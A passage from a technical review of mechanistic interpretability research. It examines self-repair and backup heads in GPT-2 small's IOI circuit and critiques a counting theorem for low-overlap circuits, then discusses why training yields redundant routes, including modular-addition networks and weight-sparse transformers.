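Backup heads also respond to partial damage. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs from full strength to zero in four equal steps, and measured the average drop in performance from also removing a backup at each level. The drop rose almost linearly, from 0.047 logits to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. This fits the account from Ahmad and colleagues better than the idea that backups become active only when the name movers fail. However, these figures are averages, and several heads with different thresholds could produce a similar line.

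But a unit can follow a straight line and still contribute nothing in the intact model. If own is 1 and the slope is −1, the unit contributes 1 − 1 = 0 at a dose of +1 and 1 at a dose of 0, so it is a perfect standby even though it follows the line exactly.

Mistral has a very similar neuron in layer 24. Averaged over true and false statements, own is 0.095 and the slope is −0.093, so the neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model (0.002) and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. It is connected to the core all along, as Ahmad and colleagues say, but it supports the right verdict only when the core's signal weakens.

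The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they sound. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that many units respond in proportion to the lost signal rather than switching on at a threshold. They don't show that self-repair is always reduced opposition, and they accept that some components might still activate only after an ablation. In the IOI circuit, reduced opposition describes head 10.7 well, but it doesn't fit the eight backups as a group, which favour "Mary" before the ablation and favour it more afterwards.

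### How much of it is normalisation?

The studies report very different figures for the role of normalisation, but they measured different things.

| Study | Intervention | Quantity measured | Share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on unrelated text | How far the right token's logit recovers, relative to the head's direct effect | About 30% |
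| Gong and colleagues | Set three name movers to zero | Growth in the effect of removing a backup | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Move core neurons towards or past their value on the opposite statement | Change in another neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and the model's normalisation then amplifies what remains. Moving a neuron to its value on another statement deletes nothing, so the stream's length changes much less and sometimes increases. Normalisation also can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, because it multiplies each contribution by a positive number, yet many of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues tracked did change sign, at least at the larger doses. They agree that studies using deletion still need to control for normalisation.

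Gong and colleagues controlled for normalisation by keeping its factors at their values from the intact run. The backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because the growth in other heads' effects shrank more. So normalisation contributes to self-repair after a deletion, but it doesn't create the IOI backups.

### Self-repair and separate circuits

Self-repair and separate sufficient circuits can each occur without the other. In self-repair, other components change their contributions after an ablation while the rest of the network keeps running. A sufficient circuit performs the task when everything outside it is ablated.

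In the anti-erasure example, self-repair makes up for 70% of the ablated component's direct effect. But the only other component involved subtracts from the right answer's score, so there is no second circuit. In the ten-component sum, any three components are enough for the right answer, so there are many circuits, but there is no self-repair. Each component contributes 1 whether or not the others are present, so removing one lowers the score by exactly its direct effect.

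A standby has both properties, but the second circuit may still not be fully separate from the first. In the IOI circuit, the main name movers and the backups rely on the same earlier heads to detect the repeated name and pass that information on. Replacing the name movers with backups would therefore change only the circuit's last step. This fits the observation that most of the edges IOI sheaves share are in the early layers, though the sheaves also differ in the middle layers, which backup heads wouldn't explain.

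Chen and colleagues claim that their sheaves, unlike backup heads, are all active in the intact model. Running each sheaf alone can't establish this, because if a sheaf leaves out the main name movers, any backup heads in it may do much more than they do in the intact model. The IOI backup heads are also partly active in the intact model, so being active there doesn't clearly distinguish sheaves from backup heads.

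Researchers could settle this by adding up what a sheaf's edges to the output contribute to the logit difference in the intact model. If the sum favours "Mary" on most prompts, the last step of the sheaf is part of how GPT-2 small normally gets the answer. If it doesn't, the sheaf works only because its components behave differently when the rest of the model is off. The three-edge path would presumably fail this test, because its only edge to the output comes from the negative head 10.7.

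## Does a counting argument prove that alternatives must exist?

Searches have found low-overlap circuits for a handful of narrow tasks in small models. Chen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why such circuits should be common. They argue that a large network contains so many sets of edges that some very different sets must have nearly the same effect on the output. This counting argument is valid, but it proves only that two circuits behave like each other. The theorem assumes that they also behave like the full model.

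### Six edges and a collision

Suppose six edges affect how strongly a model prefers "Mary" to "John" on one prompt, and their effects simply add up.

| Edge | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If a circuit keeps three of the six edges, there are 20 possible circuits. The lowest total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the highest is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2, so in steps of 0.1 there are only 13 possible totals. Because there are more circuits than totals, at least two circuits must have the same total (the pigeonhole principle).

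In this case, {a, c, f} and {b, d, e} match because both total 1.6, and they have no edges in common. But the principle doesn't guarantee that matching sets will have no edges in common. For example, {a, b, f} and {b, c, e} both total 1.7 and share edge b. If the circuits have to match on two prompts, the principle no longer guarantees any match. With 13 possible totals on each prompt, there are 169 combinations, so all 20 circuits could have different ones.

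### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the residual stream as a sum and a circuit as a choice of which terms to keep, ignoring normalisation. The final rescaling can't change which name scores highest, but earlier rescalings can change what later components compute, and a circuit that deletes 96% of the edges might change those earlier rescalings a lot.

The theorem also assumes that the logits respond linearly, meaning that on a given prompt each edge has a fixed effect on them, whichever other edges are present. This is a reasonable approximation when one removes a few edges, but these circuits leave out nearly all of them. The assumption also fails for edges in series. Suppose a signal passes through three edges in a row and adds 1 to Mary's logit. Cutting any one edge lowers the logit by 1, and so does cutting all three, but a linear formula predicts that cutting all three lowers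 it by 3. Backups cause the opposite error, because removing them together with the main name movers causes a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses.

Chen and colleagues point out that a network of piecewise-linear units is exactly linear as long as every unit stays on the same linear piece. They list GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, as an example, but GELU is a smooth curve and not piecewise linear. Attention also multiplies signals together, so fixing the state of every MLP unit would not make a transformer linear.

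Finally, the theorem assumes that the full model's top logit exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ on every prompt, and that a circuit moves each logit by at most δ, which is less than γ/2. For example, suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 10 and the runner-up a logit of 6, a margin of 4. If the circuit moves each logit by less than 2, "Mary" stays above 8 and every other logit stays below 8, so the answer can't change.

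As written, the second half of this assumption applies to every circuit, including one with no edges. If that were true, every circuit would be faithful, and any two disjoint sets of edges would be enough to prove the theorem. Chen and colleagues presumably mean it to apply only to the two circuits they construct, but then they are assuming that those two circuits are faithful.

The assumption is also stricter than the test in most of their experiments, where a circuit only has to rank one name above another. When Edge Pruning searched for circuits that matched the model's full output, a standard closer to the theorem's, even the two least similar IOI circuits it found shared a third of their edges. That search did not penalise overlap, so less similar circuits may exist. However, the 4.1% pair is not an example of what the theorem describes.

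### How the proof works

The proof starts by listing each edge's effect on every logit for every prompt. With N prompts and m logits per prompt, each edge's list has D = N × m numbers. Because of linearity, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists.

Next, it rounds every number in the circuit's total to the nearest multiple of δ. If no edge changes any logit by more than B, the totals for a circuit with s edges lie between −sB and sB. The number of possible rounded lists, or bins, is therefore at most

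K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two circuits in the same bin differ by at most δ on every logit, because each is within δ/2 of the same rounded value. If there are more circuits with s edges than there are bins, some bin must contain two of them.

A further count ensures that the two circuits have little overlap. Let V be the number of sets of s edges whose IoU with a given set is above a chosen limit τ. If a bin contains more than V + 1 circuits, one can pick any of them, and at least one of the others must have an IoU of τ or less with it. An average bin contains the number of circuits divided by K, so a suitable pair exists whenever

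(number of sets of s edges) / K > 1 + V.

Finally, under the margin assumption, if both circuits' logits are within γ/2 of the full model's, both give the full model's answer on every prompt.

### Two circuits can agree and both be wrong

The theorem's formal statement omits this counting condition. It assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with matching effects exist, and concludes that the model has two faithful low-overlap circuits. Showing that such sets exist is left to the lemmas in the proof.

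The lemmas leave a more serious gap. They show that two circuits are close to each other, but the final step needs both to be close to the full model. Suppose that without any of the six edges in the toy example, the model scores "John" 2 higher than "Mary". With all six, it scores "Mary" higher by 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. In each of the two matching circuits with no shared edges, the "Mary" score minus the "John" score is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, so the circuits agree exactly and both answer "John". Chen and colleagues write that each circuit's logits are within δ plus a small error of the full model's, but the preceding steps don't imply this.

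Choosing the fullest bin probably makes the problem worse. A random set of 1,200 edges from GPT-2 small contains only about six of the 157 edges into the output, so most such sets probably can't do IOI. The fullest bin is therefore likely to contain circuits that fail in the same way.

The formula for a circuit's logits also contains a slip. It starts from the full model's logits and adds the effects of the edges the circuit keeps. In the toy example, keeping all six edges would then give 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4, although keeping everything should return the full model's 1.2. The formula is right only if the effects of all the edges sum to zero. The natural correction is to subtract the effects of the removed edges:

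circuit = full model − sum of removed effects.

For edges a, c and f, this gives the correct value, 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. The correction shifts every circuit's total by the same amount, so circuits that matched before still match. But it also shows that the margin assumption is a strong one, because a circuit of 1,200 edges stays close to the full model only if the effects of the other 31,300 edges nearly cancel out.

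### The count for GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues don't check whether GPT-2 small meets the counting condition. The following calculation is not in their paper. It uses round numbers close to their best IOI pair: 32,500 edges, 1,200 edges per circuit and an IoU of at most 4.1%, which means two circuits share at most 94 edges.

Two random sets of this size share 44 edges on average. The probability that they share 95 or more is about 2⁻³⁸, or one in 370 billion. The condition can therefore hold only if there are fewer than about 370 billion bins.

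Suppose the rounding step δ equals B, the largest effect of any edge. Each number in the list then has 2 × 1,200 + 1 = 2,401 possible values. Three numbers give about 14 billion bins, which is few enough for the theorem to apply, but four give about 33 trillion, which is too many. If one logit difference summarises each prompt, the theorem guarantees a low-overlap match on three prompts. If the list includes the logit of every token, as in the proof, the guarantee doesn't cover even one prompt.

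More generous assumptions don't extend the guarantee much. The average logit difference on IOI is 3.56, so δ could be almost 1.78 on a typical prompt. If no edge changed the logit difference by more than 0.01, there would be 15 possible values per prompt, and the guarantee would cover nine prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance on 100,000.

The result is worse under the proof's own definition of an edge, which counts the whole output of a head or MLP as one edge. GPT-2 small then has only 12 × 13 = 156 edges. Two circuits that each keep 15 edges can share at most one if their IoU must be 4.1% or less. Random pairs share two or more 44% of the time, so the condition allows at most two bins, too few even for a single logit. The closest experimental counterpart under this definition is node overlap, which was 64% for the best IOI pair.

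Low-overlap faithful circuits can still exist when the counting condition isn't met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Searches have found such circuits in GPT-2 small without it. But the theorem doesn't explain why they exist, and it gives no reason to expect them in other models.

### Counting the faithful circuits directly

These objections do not apply to a simpler result. For any definition of faithfulness and any faithful set of 1,200 edges, only one in 370 billion sets of that size shares 95 or more edges with it. So if more than one in 370 billion sets are faithful, at least one of them must share fewer than 95 edges with the first, giving an IoU of 4.1% or less. The argument does not depend on linearity, margins or bins, and it applies to every faithful circuit of that size.

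A stronger theorem gives a much lower threshold. In the toy example, the simple argument guarantees two disjoint working circuits only if all 20 sets of three edges work, because any given set shares an edge with 18 of the other 19. But the 20 sets form ten pairs, each consisting of a set and the three edges it leaves out. If 11 sets work, two of them must come from the same pair, and those two are disjoint. *Intersection Problems in Extremal Combinatorics* (Ellis, 2021) uses this pairing argument to introduce the study of how large a collection of sets can be if every two of them overlap by a certain amount.

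*A complete intersection theorem for sets of bounded size* (Gu and Wu, 2026) restates Ahlswede and Khachatrian's exact result for sets of equal size. If every two sets share at least t elements, the largest possible collection consists of all sets that contain at least t + r elements of some fixed group of t + 2r. The best value of r depends on the sizes involved. For t = 95 and sets of 1,200 edges, r = 3 is best for networks with about 28,200 to 36,900 edges, according to the ranges in *Erdős-Ko-Rado Theorem for Bounded Multisets* (2023).

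The largest collection of circuits without a low-overlap pair therefore consists of every set that contains at least 98 of 101 particular edges, which is about one in 2⁴⁵⁵ sets. If a larger proportion of sets is faithful, some pair of them has an IoU of 4.1% or less. Gu and Wu also prove the corresponding result for sets of at most a given size, which suits searches that penalise extra edges instead of fixing their number.

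The difference between the two thresholds could matter in practice. If every faithful circuit must contain the 11 edges that appear in all 20 penalised IOI sheaves, then at most about one in 2⁵² sets of 1,200 edges is faithful. That is too few for the simple argument, which needs one in 2³⁸, but the fraction could still be far above the other threshold, one in 2⁴⁵⁵.

Ellis notes that the largest collections in such problems often consist of all the sets that contain some small fixed part. For circuits, that part would be a common core. But a smaller collection of heavily overlapping circuits need not have a core, because different pairs can overlap in different places.

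Nobody seems to have estimated what proportion of GPT-2 small's edge sets are faithful. There are about 2⁷⁴⁰⁴ sets of 1,200 edges, so even the lower threshold requires more than 2⁶⁹⁴⁹ faithful ones. Random sampling is unlikely to settle the question, because the proportion could be above the threshold and still be far too small to show up in any feasible sample.

### Prompts that test the same thing

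With 2,401 possible values per number, the stronger theorem also lets the pigeonhole argument guarantee a low-overlap match on about 40 numbers instead of three.

Forty might be enough if edges affect similar prompts in similar ways. Chen and colleagues used IOI prompts from 15 templates with two name orders, which makes at most 30 kinds of prompt. If each edge had exactly the same effect on every prompt of the same kind, two circuits that matched on one prompt of each kind would match on all the others, whether there were 300 prompts or 100,000. The argument therefore depends on the number of independent patterns the effects follow, which could be far lower than the number of prompts.

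Real effects are less uniform than this. Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's effect varies considerably between prompts, and small differences can add up over 1,200 edges. Researchers could measure the effects of many edges on many prompts and count how many patterns they need to reproduce a circuit's total to within half the margin. A low count would be good evidence that GPT-2 small contains low-overlap circuits that agree with each other on IOI, but it would not show that those circuits get the right answer.

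### Low overlap from idle edges

Even if a counting argument guarantees two faithful circuits, both might use the same mechanism. The three-edge IOI path gets most prompts right by itself. Suppose this counts as faithful and adding other edges never reduces faithfulness. Then every set of 1,200 edges that contains the path is faithful. About one in 20,000 sets of that size contains it, far more than the counting result requires. Two such sets typically share the path and about 44 other edges, for an IoU of 2%. They would easily be counted as distinct circuits even though both would get the answer from the same three edges.

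The same would happen with any working circuit of up to about 50 edges. Ruling this out requires circuits with no idle edges, a condition that neither the theorem nor the simpler counting result includes. The size penalty in Chen and colleagues' searches discourages idle edges but doesn't guarantee their absence, and most edges in their penalised IOI sheaves added little accuracy.

What it means to have no idle parts is itself ambiguous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four standards, which they illustrate with a small network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it has six components:

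- v₁ computes x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
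| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit anywhere in the network is smaller | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ shows why testing parts one at a time isn't enough. Removing v₂ alone breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works on its own. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reports a similar problem with the criteria that Wang and colleagues introduced for the IOI circuit. A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by those criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that is all three.

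The little network also clearly has several distinct circuits. Of its 64 subsets, 16 compute x₂, and five of these are subset-minimal. Three of the five share no components with each other: v₁ alone, v₂ with v₄, and v₃ with v₅. The complement of each always outputs 0, which is right for half the inputs, so all three also pass the complement test. When v₁ is removed, for example, the other two circuits both remain but cancel each other out. The complements of the IOI sheaves may fail because of similar interference.

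### When adding parts never hurts

Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if a circuit that passes always still passes after parts are added. Under a monotonic test, removing parts one at a time is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit. The test isn't monotonic on the XOR network, because v₁ passes alone but fails when v₂ is added.

A monotonic test also limits how many separate circuits there can be. If removing a group of parts breaks the full network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one of those parts. Hadad and colleagues call such a group a blocking set. In GPT-2 small, cutting any two of the three edges in the IOI path lowers accuracy to about 31%. If the test were monotonic, each faithful circuit would need at least two of those three edges, so any two circuits would share at least one. They could still differ in all their other edges.

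Accuracy with everything else set to zero is not monotonic, though. The three-edge path works by itself but fails when 31,000 other edges are included. Hadad and colleagues use a much stricter test, which is monotonic. The circuit's output must stay close to the full network's for every input in a continuous range, whatever values the parts outside the circuit take within a suitable range. Putting a part back only gives it a value that the test already covered, so the circuit still passes.

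So far they have certified circuits only in small image classifiers. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they first required circuits to be robust to changes in the input. Circuits chosen by testing sample inputs met this requirement in 19% of cases. Certified circuits always met it and were slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13, but finding one took about ten minutes instead of less than a second. A test like this would probably rule out many of the IOI sheaves, but current verification tools can't handle a model as large as GPT-2 small.

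### Why nobody can list all the circuits

The direct approach would be to find every minimal circuit and compare them, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that this is intractable in general, even for a plain MLP. Deciding whether an MLP contains a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for a single input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and a fast one would also solve thousands of other hard problems. Counting the sufficient circuits and finding one that works on every possible input are both even harder.

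Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. The algorithm keeps track of a circuit that works and a smaller one inside it that fails, starting with the whole network and the empty circuit. It tests a circuit halfway between them, uses it to replace whichever of the two gave the same result, and repeats until they differ by a single part, whose removal breaks the working circuit. With 32,491 edges, this takes about 15 tests. But the result can contain any number of parts that contribute nothing, so two quasi-minimal circuits can look very different and still rely on the same few edges. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

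They also consider redundancy directly, by asking whether a network's answer stays the same when any k neurons in a chosen group are removed. Checking this is also intractable in general, but manageable if the group is small. An exhaustive test like Yavuz's, with its 12 neurons, is therefore feasible, but not one on all the edges of GPT-2 small.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs also don't show how many circuits a trained model has. That number depends on the trained weights, and none of these counting arguments uses them.

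## Why would training leave spare routes in a dense network?

Training sets a model's weights to lower its loss, and those weights determine how many circuits the model has. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A component that duplicates another's job could be doing something else, so spare routes look wasteful. McGrath and colleagues note that the Hydra effect protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use.

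### Extra contributors still lower the loss

After the model ranks the right answer first, increasing its lead still lowers the loss. If only "Mary" and "John" were possible and "Mary" led by z logits, the loss would be −log σ(z), which is 0.049 for a lead of 3 and 0.0025 for a lead of 6. In the ten-component sum, three components are enough for the right answer, but the other seven can still lower the loss by increasing the lead, so training favours keeping them. In real text, the lead has a limit because other words could come next. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49% on IOI, and Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model avoid overconfidence.

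This explains partial contributors better than it explains complete duplicates. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but parts with different jobs can look redundant on a narrow slice of the training text. The eight backup heads they found fit this idea. Four behave much like the main name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Training may have kept each head because it helps with other sentences.

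Li and Subramani provide some evidence from ten training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. They measured how much of a prompt's circuit consists of heads and MLP blocks that appear in the circuits for at least 95% of the task's prompts. In the first 32 billion tokens of training, this share was 44% to 67%, depending on the task. From about 400 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, it was 0% to 26%. The share could have fallen because training gradually added alternative components, or because components became more specialised and different prompts came to need different ones.

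### Imperfect copies in modular addition

Small networks trained on modular addition show more clearly how several copies of one algorithm can develop. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. About a third of these networks placed the numbers around several circles, each in a different order, and the paper focuses on those networks.

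They found two ways of using a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between them and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. For inputs a and b, a Pizza circle gives each possible answer c a score of

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59),

where k determines the order of the numbers on the circle. The second factor is highest when c is the right answer. The first is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet.

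One network used circles with k = 3, 17 and 44. When a and b differ by 10, the first factor is 0.03, 0.93 and 0.13 for these circles, so the network has to rely mostly on the second. For other differences, it relies mostly on a different circle. The network was right on 32.8% of inputs with only one circle and on 91.4% with all three. Zhong and colleagues describe this as error correction by an ensemble.

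Each of these circles fails on many inputs, so none is a spare route for modular addition as a whole. But if a researcher tested only doubling, where a = b, the first factor would be 1 on every circle, and by the formula each circle would get the right answer alone, though by a small margin. The researcher would find three separate sufficient circuits in a network that needs all its circles for its full task. IOI is also a very small part of what GPT-2 small learned to do, so some of the alternative circuits for IOI could arise in the same way.

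The same network had three other circles that worked best where the main ones failed. They had little influence on the answer and were right on only 16.7% of inputs by themselves. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles formed early in training to compensate for the main ones, and that weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, later removed most of their influence. If so, some spare structure could be left over from an earlier stage of training.

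*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Each circle, or frequency, narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network combines the groups. A single frequency can solve the task, but it separates the right answer from its neighbours only slightly, so training rarely produces that solution.

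They also prove how many frequencies are enough for a comfortable margin. If a network uses m random frequencies for addition modulo n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 59, δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.9, eight of the 29 available frequencies are enough, and for n = 590, eleven are enough. More frequencies widen the margin, which favours keeping them during training. But networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer learned only about this many, a number that grows logarithmically with n, so training doesn't add frequencies without limit.

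He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron learned one of 11 possible frequencies, so an average of about 47 neurons shared each one. A single neuron's contribution to the output scores is noisy, but neurons with the same frequency have different phases, so much of the noise cancels in the sum. In the idealised case, the scores for 3 + 5 are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer (8), 4.75 for double each input (6 and 10), and −1 for everything else.

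He and colleagues also explain why so many neurons end up with the same frequency. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest until it dominates. When the starting weights are small, this happens independently in each neuron, so many neurons can end up with the same frequency. The extra neurons are still useful, because for a fixed number of neurons, using every frequency with evenly spread phases gave the largest lead for the right answer.

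These networks are a poor model of language models in that they have far more neurons than modular addition needs. A language model has to fit an enormous number of tasks into its weights, so a component that adds a little to one task's margin could be more useful for another task.

### Did dropout create the backups?

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads come from training with dropout. Suppose the loss is 0.05 when a signal gets through and 3 when it doesn't, and that dropout randomly blocks any one copy of the signal 10% of the time. With one copy, the average loss is 0.35. With two copies blocked independently, both are blocked only 1% of the time, and the average loss falls to 0.08. Training would therefore favour a second copy. But standard dropout zeroes individual numbers rather than whole attention heads, so it encourages spreading a signal over many numbers more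 directly than it encourages a spare head.

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without any dropout, and they write that this disproves the hypothesis. Their result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have made GPT-2's backups stronger or more numerous. The two studies also differ in that McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers on factual prompts, while Wang and colleagues removed three heads on IOI. A better test would be to train two copies of GPT-2 small from the same starting weights, one with dropout and one without, and compare their backup heads.

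McGrath and colleagues conjecture an alternative explanation: gradient descent might occasionally break a component while updating it, and this "natural dropout" would favour networks that still work when a component fails. They give no direct evidence. One could test the idea by checking whether components suddenly fail during training, and whether backups tend to form for the ones that fail most often.

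Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of how models build up a prediction. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. They explain the IOI backups this way, with a later head supplying the name if no earlier head has. This explanation doesn't require training to have removed any heads.

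Rushing and Nanda tested iterative inference by adding a head's output back into its own input. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as expected if their output signals that the job is done. But other heads contributed more. Rushing and Nanda also point out that the IOI circuit has several steps that depend on each other. It is harder to see how later layers could repeat such a sequence. Iterative inference therefore explains spare last steps better than it explains complete spare circuits.

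### Superposition spreads one computation over many components

A network has superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether a word is a name. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows 120° apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature by measuring how far the current vector points along that feature's arrow. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. This works well as long as features rarely occur together.

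B and C each use both dimensions, but neither dimension is a spare. If the second dimension is deleted, B and C both become −0.5 and the network can't tell them apart. A computation can therefore involve many components without containing two separate sufficient routes. Superposition is a reason to expect fewer complete duplicates, because it occurs when space is scarce.

A dense network can contain alternative circuits if a feature is spread across enough neurons. Suppose each of 100 neurons adds 1 to the right answer's lead, plus independent interference from other features with a standard deviation of 5. The total lead averages 100 with a standard deviation of 50, so the answer is right about 98% of the time. Any 25 of the neurons give an average lead of 25 with a standard deviation of 25, and are right about 84% of the time. The neurons can therefore be split into four disjoint sets that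 each do fairly well, but all four are samples of one computation. On a narrow task, a search could do better than 84% by choosing neurons whose interference happens to help on that task's prompts.

McGrath and colleagues mention that others have suggested superposition as a cause of the Hydra effect, but don't test this. The arithmetic above explains why part of a network might be enough to produce a behaviour, but not why other components would increase their contribution after an ablation.

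### Flat directions in the loss

Networks with different weights can have exactly the same loss. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A direction in which the weights can change without affecting the loss is called flat.

This kind of redundancy is between different networks, whereas a circuit is a subset of the parts of one network with fixed weights. Rescaling a neuron gives infinitely many equivalent networks, but the same edges have the same function in each, so it adds no new circuits.

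Some flat directions affect how many circuits the final network has. Suppose two identical neurons have output weights u and v, and only the sum u + v affects the answer. The weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) then make the network compute the same function, with the same loss. The first and last networks use one neuron, while the middle one uses both at half strength. If half strength is enough to get the right answer, the middle network has two sufficient circuits.

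Weight decay can determine where on such a line training ends. The table compares the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalizes, for one route of strength 1 and two parallel routes of strength ½ each. A route's strength is the product of the weights along it, and each route uses the weights that give that strength with the smallest sum of squares.

| Weights in each route | One route | Two half-strength routes |
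|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.78 |

In this simplified case, weight decay favours splitting the last step, neither favours nor penalises copying a whole neuron, and works against longer separate routes. The resulting network would share its early steps and spread out the later ones. The IOI sheaves from Chen and colleagues also share edges mainly in the early layers. But real components have many weights and do more than multiply, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

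### What happens when most weights are zero?

If spare routes accumulate because ordinary training doesn't limit the number of connections, training with a limit should leave fewer spare routes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with such a limit. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

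The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a learned mask was used to find the smallest circuit that reached a given loss, usually 0.15, with every node outside the circuit held at its average value. A node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single nonzero weight, which is a much finer unit than an edge between a head and an MLP. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data.

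That ratio doesn't measure redundancy, because counting edges favours sparse models. A dense model in which ten neurons each read from the same ten channels has 100 edges, compared with 20 in a sparse model where each neuron reads from only two of the channels. Both models have the same number of nodes, and neither necessarily has a spare route.

The ablations are more relevant because removing the few nodes in a sparse model's circuit severely damaged performance on the task, even though the rest of the network stayed intact. A complete spare route should have prevented this, unless the remaining parts interfered with it. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to follow in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

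Even so, sparse training didn't remove all redundancy. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, Gao and colleagues sometimes deleted nodes that seemed redundant and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate. They also omitted 11 attention channels and 48 neurons from their simplified account of the circuit. From that account, they correctly predicted that a very long list would make the model lose track of the nesting, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Dense and sparse models may therefore sometimes use similar algorithms, with the dense version spread over more parts.

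*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight that can be explained may still belong to several mechanisms.

A 2026 replication with models trained on simple stories mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The difference was clear when the models had to choose the right pronoun. On another task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

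The replication also gave reasons to doubt that the circuits are faithful to what the sparse models normally do. It searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Some nodes also responded to different things in the pruned circuits than in the full model. When the normalisation factors were fixed at their full-model values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, apparently because the small circuits had relied on normalisation to amplify a few of the model's many small contributions.

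One experiment comes close to looking for alternative circuits in a sparse model. The prompts resembled "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". The two names always had opposite genders during the search, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 reached the required loss. On new prompts where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, as expected if they used the second rule. Searches in one sparse model can therefore return circuits that behave very differently outside the original prompts. The full model might contain both rules, with the first usually determining the output, or the search might have built the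 second out of parts that normally do something else.

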